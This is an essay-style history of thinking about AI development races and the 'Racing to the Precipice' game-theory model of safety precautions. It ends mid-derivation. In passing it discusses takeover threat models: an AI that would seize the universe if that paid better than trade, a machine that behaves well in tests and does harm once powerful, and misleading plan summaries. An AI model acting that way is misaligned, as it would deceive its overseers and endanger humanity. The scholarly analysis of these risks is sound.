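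He also expected safety to add little work. He estimated that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the project, so a careless rival would gain less from skipping it than from having more money or better staff. But with vast computing power, researchers could produce an AI by automated trial and error, and safety might then become most of the work. Any project that "cheated" would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred. He also noted that the smaller a project's lead, the less time it would have for a controlled ascent. Yudkowsky had therefore connected precautions with the number of competitors and the size of the lead by 2001, though he had no model of how developers would choose.

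### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A machine that tries to find out what its programmers want will inherit their limitations. Yudkowsky's next proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), was to make the machine serve humanity's wishes instead. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were closer to the people we would like to be. It would act where those wishes agree. Burden, who quotes the full definition, describes it as more a design philosophy than a blueprint.

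*Creating Friendly AI* gives an example of how wishes might converge. On an imaginary planet, two parties fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone to drive on the right and the Sinisters want everyone to drive on the left, but both ultimately want fewer deaths on the road. Suppose driving on the left would save 1,000 lives a year. If the Dexters knew this and could set aside party loyalty, they would want to drive on the left too. The machine would then have one coherent wish to carry out, although a vote held today might go the other way.

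Now suppose two religious groups each want sole possession of the same holy hill. Each side learns everything about the hill's history, listens to the other for a thousand years, and still wants it. Knowing more does not settle the dispute, because they never disagreed about the facts. The machine should not award the hill to anyone. But it might find that almost everyone on both sides wants no one killed over the hill, and act only on that wish.

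For Yudkowsky, this kind of agreement depended on how strong and clear a preference was, as well as on how many people held it. He wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent, and that blocking an action should take less agreement than starting one. He gave no formula for either. He hoped the proposal would also give people less reason to fight over who builds the machine, since every builder's machine would be guided by the preferences of the same humanity, but this works only if rivals believe that the builders are really following the proposal.

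Most of the hard parts remained unsolved. Nobody knew how to compute what a person would want with more knowledge, and the answer might depend on the order in which the person learned things. Yudkowsky did not settle how much agreement would be enough, or whether to count animals and people not yet born. The definition also requires the machine to extrapolate our wishes as we would wish it to, which is circular unless the programmers choose a starting method. That choice gives them back some of the power the proposal was meant to take away. The extrapolated wishes might also horrify people today.

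### Finishing first

Yudkowsky thought that the first AI to redesign itself could have almost absolute power over the world, so the outcome for humanity would depend mainly on that one machine. This is known as a first-mover effect. He expected a Friendly AI to use its power to become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system that would stop anyone from harming others. He thought a world of many independent superintelligences would sooner or later include an aggressor, just as going through a deck of cards eventually turns up the ace of spades. If each superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among a hundred would be 63 per cent. He left the final decision about a Sysop to the machine because he thought it would understand the consequences better than its programmers.

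The institute's strategy was therefore for a small, careful group to finish a safe AI before a careless group finished any AI. Hibbard objected in *SIAI CV critique* that the institute was very unlikely to beat Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Pentagon and the Japanese government. If it came close, he wrote, the American government would take over the project. He recalled that officials had threatened a Wisconsin professor, George Davida, with prison after he tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

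The AI researcher Shane Legg made a similar objection in 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that a safe AI and an unsafe one were different machines, not one design with Friendliness added or left out, so leaving it out would not make the safe one arrive sooner. He said he would have to put his rivals and the time pressure out of his mind to see the problem clearly.

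This is a good answer to someone who wants to cut corners, but it doesn't address Legg's point about who would finish first. If every careless project would end in disaster, a group with a 1 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of then getting safety right adds 0.9 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. A faster group with a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of getting safety right adds 2 points. Great care adds little to that chance if it makes winning nearly impossible, unless the leading group adopts the careful group's methods, as the institute did try to persuade other projects to do. Shulman, who joined the same discussion, accepted that giving up some precautions to beat a more reckless rival could be correct in principle, but warned that people would apply this reasoning in a biased way. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind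 in 2010.

### A tool instead of an agent

Critics of the plan rarely agreed on an alternative. *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* lists seven suggestions, from computer security to giving up on the Singularity. The best-known alternative came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He argued that a machine built to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because it would act on any error in the theory before people could notice it. He saw no need to build such an agent, since a powerful AI could be a tool instead.

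Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, and which the driver can ignore. A more powerful tool would likewise calculate which action best achieves some result and explain the likely consequences and the alternatives, but it would not carry out the action. If its recommended cure for a disease involved killing the patients, a person would read this and reject it.

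Yudkowsky replied the following month that people can check a route because it is short and they know what they want from it. A plan to cure cancer or reform an economy might have millions of consequences. To write a useful summary, the machine would have to know which of them people care about, and that is a large part of the Friendliness problem. If it searched for the plan that users would rate most highly, it might also find one whose description was misleading. Others replied that someone would turn the tool into an agent anyway, because a machine that acts immediately is worth more than one that waits for permission. (Some writers proposed confining a powerful machine instead, an idea that Vinge had already rejected.)

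Karnofsky was right that a very capable AI did not have to begin as an agent. For several years the leading language models mostly answered questions and left people to decide what to do. Companies then let them run programs and carry out long tasks, as his critics had predicted. People who review an AI's plan still catch many errors when they can understand it, so his proposal works best for modest tasks and worst for those that would need a superintelligence.

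### Was the institute a competitor?

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, revisited whether the institute should ever have planned to build Friendly AI itself. He had argued against the plan since 2004, when he suggested that the institute publicise the dangers and look into ways of making people more intelligent. He thought the plan would have been bad even if safety had turned out to be technically easy. A small team that needed speed and secrecy could not submit its work to thousands of outside experts. Cryptographers do this with their security proofs, and still sometimes discover years later that a supposedly proven system is insecure. He added that no one had written down a fair procedure for deciding what such a powerful machine should do.

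There is strong evidence that the institute meant to compete during its first decade. Its official purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that "'Someone' is us", as quoted in a comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*.

Habryka, who had spent time with the institute's researchers nearly every week for about a decade, disagreed. He thought they had mostly tried to work out how to build a safe AI so that whoever came closest could use the answer. He wrote that there was a huge difference between planning to take over the world and advising people who were going to build such a machine anyway. After this discussion, Dai changed his description of the plan from "to take over the world" to building a "world-altering" AI. The two men were partly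 describing different periods, since Habryka came to know the institute after the years that mattered most to Dai. Another commenter recalled that around 2016 the institute had switched to designing a more limited machine, which would only keep the world stable while people worked out the rest.

It is much less clear whether the plan made anyone else hurry. One commenter doubted that DeepMind's founders ever saw the institute as a rival, because their technical approach was very different. He thought Yudkowsky's publicity had probably done more to speed things up. According to an article Dai cited, Legg first encountered the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor. Dai also believed the institute's plan had made it harder for people who wanted a pause to be heard. Another participant asked for examples, but no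 one in the discussion gave any.

Yudkowsky has since abandoned the plan. In 2001 he called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility", and he now campaigns for a worldwide ban. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from the online companion to his book with Soares, argues that it does not matter who wins the race, because nobody knows how to control the result. According to a footnote quoted in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, both men want people to enhance human intelligence before trying to make a superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky had considered that option in December 2002. He offered to share his ideas with anyone willing to spend at least $100 million a year on it, but thought humanity was not paying enough attention.

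## Why developers were expected to race

Yudkowsky's plan to finish a safe AI before less careful developers finished theirs assumed that other people would be trying to build one. Vinge and Joy had already expected competition to keep people from holding back, but neither said much about how. Other writers worked this out gradually between 2002 and 2011, starting with a different technology.

### Arming and striking first

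In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom relayed an argument that if several states had advanced nanotechnology, they would face both arms race instability and crisis instability. Each state would gain by building more weapons, so the build-up would escalate out of control, and each would also gain by striking first.

Either problem can occur alone. Two states that keep their missiles in hidden submarines may go on building more, but neither wants to strike first because the other could still retaliate. If they instead have only a few bombers parked in the open, they may not want larger air forces, but in a crisis each has a good reason to destroy the other's bombers on the ground. According to the argument Bostrom reported, nanotechnology would be worse than nuclear weapons in both respects, and two evenly matched rivals would arm as fast as they could until a crisis led them to fight.

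Bostrom did not think foresight would prevent an arms race, since people had predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway. He expected nanotechnology to be hard to regulate, because it requires neither rare isotopes nor large, recognisable factories. He also thought military competition would make accidents more likely. Engineers could make self-copying machines nearly harmless, for example by making them depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, but a state preparing for war might not accept such limits. It might keep its weapons risky on purpose, to make its threats more frightening.

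In a later note, Bostrom cited the physicist Mark Gubrud on the same danger. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) dates Gubrud's conference paper to 1997 and quotes its proposed remedy, that nations give up some sovereignty and let inspectors in.

Bostrom's passage was about weapons, and he did not extend it to AI. The same list of dangers has an entry on badly programmed superintelligence, where he attributed the disaster to a mistake by the builders and did not mention rivals.

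### Winning for good

Bostrom's idea of a singleton was a reason to think an AI race might matter more than an ordinary arms race. He had been using the word since at least November 1998, when he told a mailing list that he was still looking for a really good definition (Bostrom 1998). *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note that a journal printed in 2006, gave one. A singleton can prevent any rival to its power and has effective control over major matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

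The definition covers much more than a dictator or a single machine. A singleton could contain many independent people with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Even a moral code could be one, if everybody followed it and gave preference to others who did. Bostrom argued that all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which each party acting for itself produces a result that nobody wants. He listed dangerous arms races first among these problems, and noted that they are expensive even when they do not end in war.

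A singleton could stop an arms race, but it could also emerge from one. Bostrom thought a state or group with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use that lead to prevent everyone else from catching up. A rival that came second might therefore stay behind permanently.

Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could be very bad. When a state ruins its economy today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, and surveillance might let it last for ever. Bostrom thought that a singleton created by agreement, before anyone had a decisive lead, could share the benefits more fairly than one created by the winner. He also warned that trying to create one by force, while other powers could still resist, would carry its own risks. He still thought it more likely than not that a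 singleton would eventually form.

### One group or most people

Yudkowsky (2006) made a similar point from the perspective of a small research group. In a draft chapter, he sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most people, or most countries, to behave in a certain way. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects, and Yudkowsky considered such strategies impossible.

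Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most realistic. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but far easier than pushing through a global political change, which takes decades of work and a good deal of luck. A majoritarian strategy could still work for AI if no single machine could do catastrophic damage. A law might then require researchers to publish their plans for keeping AI friendly, or punish those whose machines did harm. Some people would break the law, as some commit crimes now, but society would survive.

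A law that most developers obeyed would be useless if there were a first-mover effect and a developer who broke the law built the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky's example of a first mover was the human species. Chimpanzees are very close to us in evolutionary terms, but humans crossed the important thresholds a little earlier and ended up with all the technology. The first superintelligence might gain a similar advantage.

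A first-mover effect therefore makes the political task smaller but the technical task harder. Only one group has to get Friendly AI right, and only once, but it must succeed on its first attempt and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky believed that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but his advice did not depend on being certain of this. A group that prepared for a first mover could switch to a majoritarian strategy if progress turned out to be slow, whereas a group that prepared only for slow progress would not have time to change its strategy if progress was fast.

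This reasoning leaves out how other people might respond to the preparations. If a group announces that it must be first because the first machine will decide everything, it gives everyone who believes that claim a reason to hurry.

### Hanson on total war

Robin Hanson raised this problem on 29 November 2008 in "Total Tech Wars", a post in his debate with Yudkowsky about the speed of self-improvement. He pointed out that any new technology can look like a battle, because some people gain more from it than others. If one side believes that its enemy wants total victory and that every gain for one is a loss for the other, it will refuse to share anything, tolerate little dissent and devote all its resources to winning. The enemy then has to do the same. Hanson called total war a self-fulfilling prophecy because it exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does.

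He was referring to remarks by Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, who contributed to the debate. Yudkowsky had described a state that was one day ahead in running copies of human researchers on computer chips. It could share its methods, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was holding back a trick that made their copies ten times faster. Shulman had doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood such a situation would leave the technology to a private company.

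Hanson agreed that some technologies could give one group enormous power, but he objected to talking as if they would. Most conflicts in modern societies take place under law and property rights, where winners rarely do the losers much harm, and he wanted firms with advanced AI to pursue profits and depend on one another in the usual way. He also thought people were biased towards seeing races. Governments have wasted money on many projects because they believed their region had to win the race for some technology, and they tend to overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead.

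Yudkowsky replied that he would never have used such an inflammatory phrase. He preferred "winner take all", by which he meant that the technology tends to give one group the option of becoming a singleton. The term described the technology rather than anyone's attitude, and the group need not use that option to hurt anybody. He then described three ways progress might go.

- On smooth ground, no group can dominate the others, even if nobody shares anything.
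- On steep ground, the result depends on sharing. If two projects start level and keep their work secret, and one improves by 10 per cent a month and the other by 8, the faster one will be three times as capable after five years. If they exchange their discoveries, neither gets far ahead.
- On ground with cliffs, one further discovery can give a group the option of taking over the world, however much it shared beforehand.

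Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy can occur only on steep ground, Yudkowsky argued, because only there do people's expectations decide whether anyone comes to dominate. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged there but that AI had cliffs. He added that a machine with bad goals would not need to have heard any talk of war. If trading with people was worth 10 to it and taking over the universe was worth 1,000, it would take over. (On those figures, even a 2 per cent chance of success would be worth more to it than trade, assuming that failure was worth nothing.)

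Hanson answered that anyone who claims a technology is far more winner-take-all than every earlier one needs a very good argument, and that he had not yet seen one. He agreed that if nobody could stop other people's attempts, and if an AI really could go from far below human ability to far above it within a week, the only reasonable plan was to be first with a friendly AI. His main doubt was whether an AI could improve that quickly. A growth spurt matters so much only if it is shorter than both one team's lead over the next and the time others need to react.

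Their disagreement about racing was therefore largely a disagreement about speed. But Hanson also argued that people act on what they believe about a technology, which matters even if Yudkowsky was right about speed. Hanson thought a project that announced its AI would take over the world could provoke a serious conflict even if AI could not do so. If AI can take over the world, the announcement may bring rivals into the race sooner. Yudkowsky protested that he was only writing a computer program and that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket, but this addressed only his own intentions, which rivals would have to judge for themselves.

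People who wanted to prevent a race later had the same worry. A friend warned Tomasik that publicity might lead governments to take AI more seriously and start racing earlier. Tomasik decided the risk was small, because powerful AI was already familiar from films, and because governments could hardly design a treaty for a technology they had never thought about. He also expected governments to be calmer if they considered the problem decades ahead.

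### Shulman and Armstrong

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considered competition between states. Several authors had wanted governments to slow AI down to allow more time to make it safe. Others had replied that this would fail because countries compete, and some compared it with failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far that comparison holds. He thought an intelligence explosion might be so fast that people would have no time to deliberate about it or supervise it.

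Sources disagree about who wrote this paper. The catalogue entry that reproduces its abstract names only Shulman, while Tomasik credits Shulman and Armstrong and says it was for a European conference on computing and philosophy in July 2009. The confusion may come from their next text on the subject, "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions", which lists both men as authors. It was a 2011 extended abstract for a collection of essays on the singularity.

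In between, the philosopher David Chalmers had discussed an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. According to a footnote that Tomasik quotes, they agreed that the armed forces would not try to prevent it, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. The cadets and staff were not AI enthusiasts, yet they very quickly arrived at Vinge's argument about bans. Still, one conversation at an academy is not evidence of what a government would do.

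Chalmers had written that humanity might be able to produce an intelligence explosion and choose not to. Shulman and Armstrong replied that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military power, which could push states into research they knew to be dangerous. They then compared AI with nuclear weapons on the value of a lead, the danger of the development itself, and the difficulty of enforcing a treaty.

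### What a lead is worth

Some early writers on AI risk worried mainly about the pace of invention after an intelligence explosion. They imagined a state that sets up an "AI Manhattan Project", gains sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years, and uses it to speed up the rest of its research. A rival only months behind could then lag by many generations of technology. Robot weapons worried them less, because a country that falls slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

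The effect depends on how much faster research becomes. Here is how much progress the leader makes, measured in years at the normal pace, before its rival starts to speed up too:

| Leader's pace of research | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 6 months | 2 years | 8 years |
| 10 times normal | 2.5 years | 10 years | 40 years |
| 100 times normal | 25 years | 100 years | 400 years |

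To judge how long a lead might last, Shulman and Armstrong looked at the first five nuclear powers. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Britain took another three years, even though its scientists had worked on the project. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that if an intelligence explosion greatly sped up research, gaps like these would let the leader make its monopoly permanent, with far less spending and loss of life than the United States would have needed to keep its own after 1949.

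The gap between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs probably makes an AI lead look longer than it would be. Soviet spies could steal a design, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium and build the bomb. A thief who copies a finished AI system needs only enough computers to run it. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that the leading AI developers were at most a few months apart. With the roughly twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, a three-month lead would equal about half a year of ordinary progress, which is too little to disarm a rival. A lead would be decisive only if the speed-up were much larger or the leader kept its secrets much better.

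Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that a lead of many generations might let a state safely disarm rivals that have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in one of the five papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, with no chance to rehearse. The defender could build decoys, move its missiles at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge economic and military advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear power.

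That argument seems right if the lead is a few years. It is less secure if the lead is forty years, because nobody can say which hiding places would still work. But a lead that long would require the large speed-up that nobody has yet seen.

A race could start even if the claim were false, because leaders act on what they believe about AI, as Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out. If a government thinks a rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons, it may attack while those weapons still work. Miles Brundage gives the same warning in his paper. This is the crisis instability that Bostrom described in 2002, with an AI project as the target, and the most dangerous form of Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy.

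### Shared danger and private prize

Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when used, but Shulman and Armstrong argued that AI would be dangerous while people were still building it. Their reason was that a machine might behave well in tests and do great harm once it was powerful.

The one partial precedent they found was the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Scientists on the Manhattan Project made informal calculations and judged this extremely improbable. A more formal analysis followed only in 1946, after the tests. Because the estimated risk was so small, the episode is little evidence of what leaders would do if the risk were serious and the weapon decisive, a choice nobody has had to make.

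Shulman and Armstrong thought that with plenty of time and a single careful project, people could very probably avoid an AI disaster. If one approach looked too dangerous, they could abandon it for a safer one. Shulman and Armstrong were much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, and they blamed the danger mostly on competition. In a race, an accident threatens all of humanity, while the benefits of being first go mainly to the winner. Each competitor therefore has reason to accept more danger than is good for humanity as a whole.

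The problem resembles pollution, except that a factory owner can poison a river and live comfortably somewhere else, while a state that causes human extinction is destroyed along with everyone else. Self-interest alone should therefore make a state fairly careful. This restraint weakens because a state that slows down on its own gives up its chance of winning the race and still faces the danger from its rivals.

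Shulman and Armstrong gave examples of what competitors might trade away. More computing power would let an AI work much faster than people or run as very many copies. Research would speed up, but people could no longer supervise it in detail. The AIs would then have to decide for themselves in many kinds of situations, so their designers would give them very general methods of deciding, whose results are harder to predict.

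They also expected the least worried developer to take the lead. Suppose five states each estimate the danger, and each independently has a one in four chance of badly underestimating it. The chance that at least one does so is about 76 per cent, and the state with the lowest estimate will see the least reason to wait. A state could therefore race ahead because of a mistaken estimate, without any malice.

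Brundage argues in the 2025 collection that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps suggests that a fast, open race might be more stable than a slow, secret one. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before powerful AI arrives, when states can easily misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. Her argument concerns war between states and does not address laboratory accidents, which haste makes more likely. It is also hard to see why states racing for military advantage would be open.

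Shulman and Armstrong noted that a race could also end badly without an accident if the winning state made its rule permanent, possibly as a totalitarian government. They still gave accidents special attention because survivors of a nuclear war or an engineered plague could eventually rebuild, while machines that killed billions would probably leave no survivors.

### A treaty worth more and harder to make

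They therefore concluded that states would gain more from an AI treaty than they had from nuclear weapons treaties. When another country acquires the bomb, other countries are worse off, but deterrence still works and the existing nuclear powers still protect their allies. But if one country develops an AI capable of an intelligence explosion, every other country risks an accident or domination. A treaty could remove the pressure to hurry, allow stricter safety measures and share the benefits among all the powers.

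They also thought such a treaty would be harder to make. AI brings large economic and medical benefits at every step, and few governments would give these up to avoid a distant and unfamiliar danger. Governments would need strong evidence that disaster was close before they accepted a complete ban. They would give up less under an agreement to develop AI more slowly and share the results, but each state would still need to know that the others were complying.

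Nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials and large, specialised equipment. Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every country that signed. Bostrom had made nearly the same complaint about nanotechnology nine years earlier. Violations would also be harder to punish than secretly building a bomb, because a country that secretly produced an intelligence explosion might soon be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

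Other writers were even more pessimistic. The legal scholar John McGinnis wrote in 2010, in a passage Tomasik quotes, that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI weapons. Tomasik also cites a 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, who found that no arms agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and was able to develop. However, Greenwood was writing about nuclear arms control, and Tomasik lists bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes.

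Shulman and Armstrong saw one possible way out. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone and take the later steps slowly. This would solve the verification problem only after someone had won the race. Competitors would still be tempted to cut corners along the way, and the losers would have to trust a winner with power close to that of a singleton.

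### What inspectors could see

Their assumption about verification is less plausible now in one respect, because advanced AI has come to look more like a nuclear programme than it did in 2011. They wrote before developers found that neural networks improve greatly with scale. The leading companies now train their systems in very large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to conceal, and only a few firms can make the most advanced chips. A treaty organisation could in principle count those chips as they left the factory and check where they went.

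But inspectors who can see a data centre don't necessarily know what it is being used for. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible equipment and a narrow range of uses, whereas civilian and military AI are closely intertwined and often work in exactly the same way. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. A developer could use the same chips to answer customers' questions and, a few hours later, to train a forbidden system. Shulman and Armstrong were too pessimistic about finding the machines, but they were right that verification would be very intrusive.

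Counting chips would also become less useful over time. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and inspectors can reliably find any group that large. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same system would need only about 3,700 chips after three years. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites, or governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it affected ordinary businesses.

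Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead of a universal treaty. A group of leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because members could sell to governments and keep access to profitable markets. A cartel might well be easier to negotiate than a universal treaty, but it would do less to prevent the accidents that worried Shulman and Armstrong most, since one could begin in a civilian laboratory that followed every rule about military use.

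Shulman and Armstrong's comparison was entirely about states. When the abstract appeared online, a reader asked whether they should also consider a race between companies, and joked that IBM might destroy humanity. Shulman and Armstrong wrote that the full paper would contain a simple model of a risky race. The danger would depend on the number of competitors, how much luck affects development time, how much speed a competitor gains by accepting more risk, and how strongly the competitors want the first AI to be safe. All of these factors apply to companies as well as governments.

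## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, expresses the argument about haste as a mathematical model of a race. Shulman and Armstrong had announced the model in their 2011 abstract. Shulman was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of Yudkowsky's institute. Bostrom's institute published the eight-page report in October 2013. The journal *AI & Society* had published a version by July 2015, though the issue is dated 2016.

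The report examines how many precautions competing teams would take when building AI. It assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful, that it might cause a disaster, and that a disaster is more likely if its builders skimp on precautions. It does not repeat the argument that a powerful machine might have harmful goals. Later models still build on the report's results. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the report's model for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

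### Nash equilibrium

The model predicts the teams' choices using the Nash equilibrium, an idea from the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two neighbouring shops are deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, each earns 10. If only one opens, it takes some of the other's customers and earns 12, while the closed shop earns 7. If both open, they split the same customers, pay more wages and earn 8 each. Each shop earns more by opening, whether the other stays closed (12 rather than 10) or opens (8 rather than 7). Both opening is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both owners would prefer that both stay closed.

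An equilibrium is a prediction about what people will do when each looks after their own interests, and it can be bad for all of them. The report's abstract says that each team takes "the correct amount of safety precautions", but the amount is correct only for that team, given what the others are doing.

### The rules of the race

The race has n teams and four steps.

1. Chance gives each team a capability c somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
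2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
3. Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, which harms everyone equally.

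For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.6 scores 0.2. A less capable team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2 scores 0.3 and wins the race. The weaker team's AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whereas the stronger team's would have had a 40 per cent chance.

The letter e stands for enmity, which is how much a team minds another team's success. At e = 0, a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors left out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. A company can have an enmity of 0.7 without hating its competitor, simply because it expects to earn 70 per cent less if the competitor wins.

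The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. The strongest possible team has µ points more capability than the weakest, while taking full precautions always lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 4, the strongest possible team can take every precaution, score 3, and still beat three quarters of the teams it might face, even if they take no precautions. If µ is 0.1, differences in capability hardly matter, and almost any team can win by being more reckless than the others.

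The teams' capabilities matter only relative to one another. If every team became more capable by the same amount, the race would be as dangerous as before. A high µ therefore means that some teams are much better at building AI than others, not that the teams are good at it in general.

The teams' choices also depend on what they know. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

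### No information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman point out that the case in which teams do not know their own capability was close to the real situation in AI research at the time. Organisations had a fairly clear idea of their resources and knowledge, but they did not know how hard AI was or which approach would succeed.

Since all the teams know equally little, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

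- The gain: its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is the chance that it was behind its best rival by less than ε. Each extra win replaces a rival's AI, worth s(1 − e) to the team on average, with its own, worth s. The difference is s·e, so the total gain is ε·s·e/µ.
- The loss: the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those cases its AI is now less likely to work by ε, so the total loss is ε/n.

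If the gain is larger than the loss, the team cuts its precautions, and if it is smaller, the team adds more. In equilibrium the two are equal:

s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions and s is 1.

The formula shows why more teams make the race more dangerous. A small cut in safety is equally likely to change who wins regardless of the number of teams. But with more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. In the formula, halving enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams or doubling µ.

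With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one team keeps to 0.5, the other can expect the following:

| Its safety level | Its chance of winning | Its expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 40.5% | 0.243 |

Neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone. But if both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, the winner's AI would always work, and each team's expected payoff would be 0.5, twice what it expects in the race. They cannot easily keep to full precautions, though, because a team that lowered its safety level to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1 would raise its own payoff to about 0.54.

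The report describes how real teams might reach such an equilibrium. One team reduces its precautions slightly, the others respond, and the process repeats in a "race to the bottom". Precautions usually don't fall all the way to zero. Bostrom restated the model in his 2014 book, and *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, points out that a team with no precautions would win a world worth nothing. Such a team would often do better to accept a smaller chance of winning something valuable. In the 2013 model, precautions disappear only as µ approaches zero, when the teams are so evenly matched that the slightest cut in precautions decides the race.

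### Private information

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not anyone else's. It can base its safety level on x, so the equilibrium is a rule, s(x), that gives a safety level for every capability.

"Racing to the Precipice" assumes that a more capable team always scores higher. Otherwise a team could improve its chances by giving up some of its capability. A team with capability x therefore wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1).

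Again, let the team lower its safety by ε. It now beats some rivals that are slightly more capable. How many depends on how tightly the scores are packed. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, the score x − s(x) rises by only 1 − s′ for each extra point of capability. A cut of ε therefore moves the team past rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable than itself. Its chance of winning rises by

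ε·(n − 1)·x^(n−2) / ((1 − s′)·µ^(n−1))

Each extra win is again worth s·e. The loss is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway, or ε·(x/µ)^(n−1). Setting the gain equal to the loss and cancelling the common terms leaves

s·e·(n − 1) = x·(1 − s′)

A rule in which safety is proportional to capability satisfies this equation. If s = kx, then s′ = k, so k·e·(n − 1) = 1 − k, which gives

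s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

As before, the safety level cannot exceed 1.

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A team with capability 0.9 chooses 0.45, and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. A weak team seldom wins, so it gains little from taking precautions, and skipping them improves its chance of winning. The danger comes from races in which even the most capable team is weak and therefore chooses a low safety level.

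### Public information

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the safety level depends on the capability gap between the top two teams. The leader's safety level is S, the second team's is t, and the leader's advantage in capability is Δ.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. Its score must be at least as high as the second team's, so it can afford to be safer by exactly its advantage in capability:

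S = Δ + t

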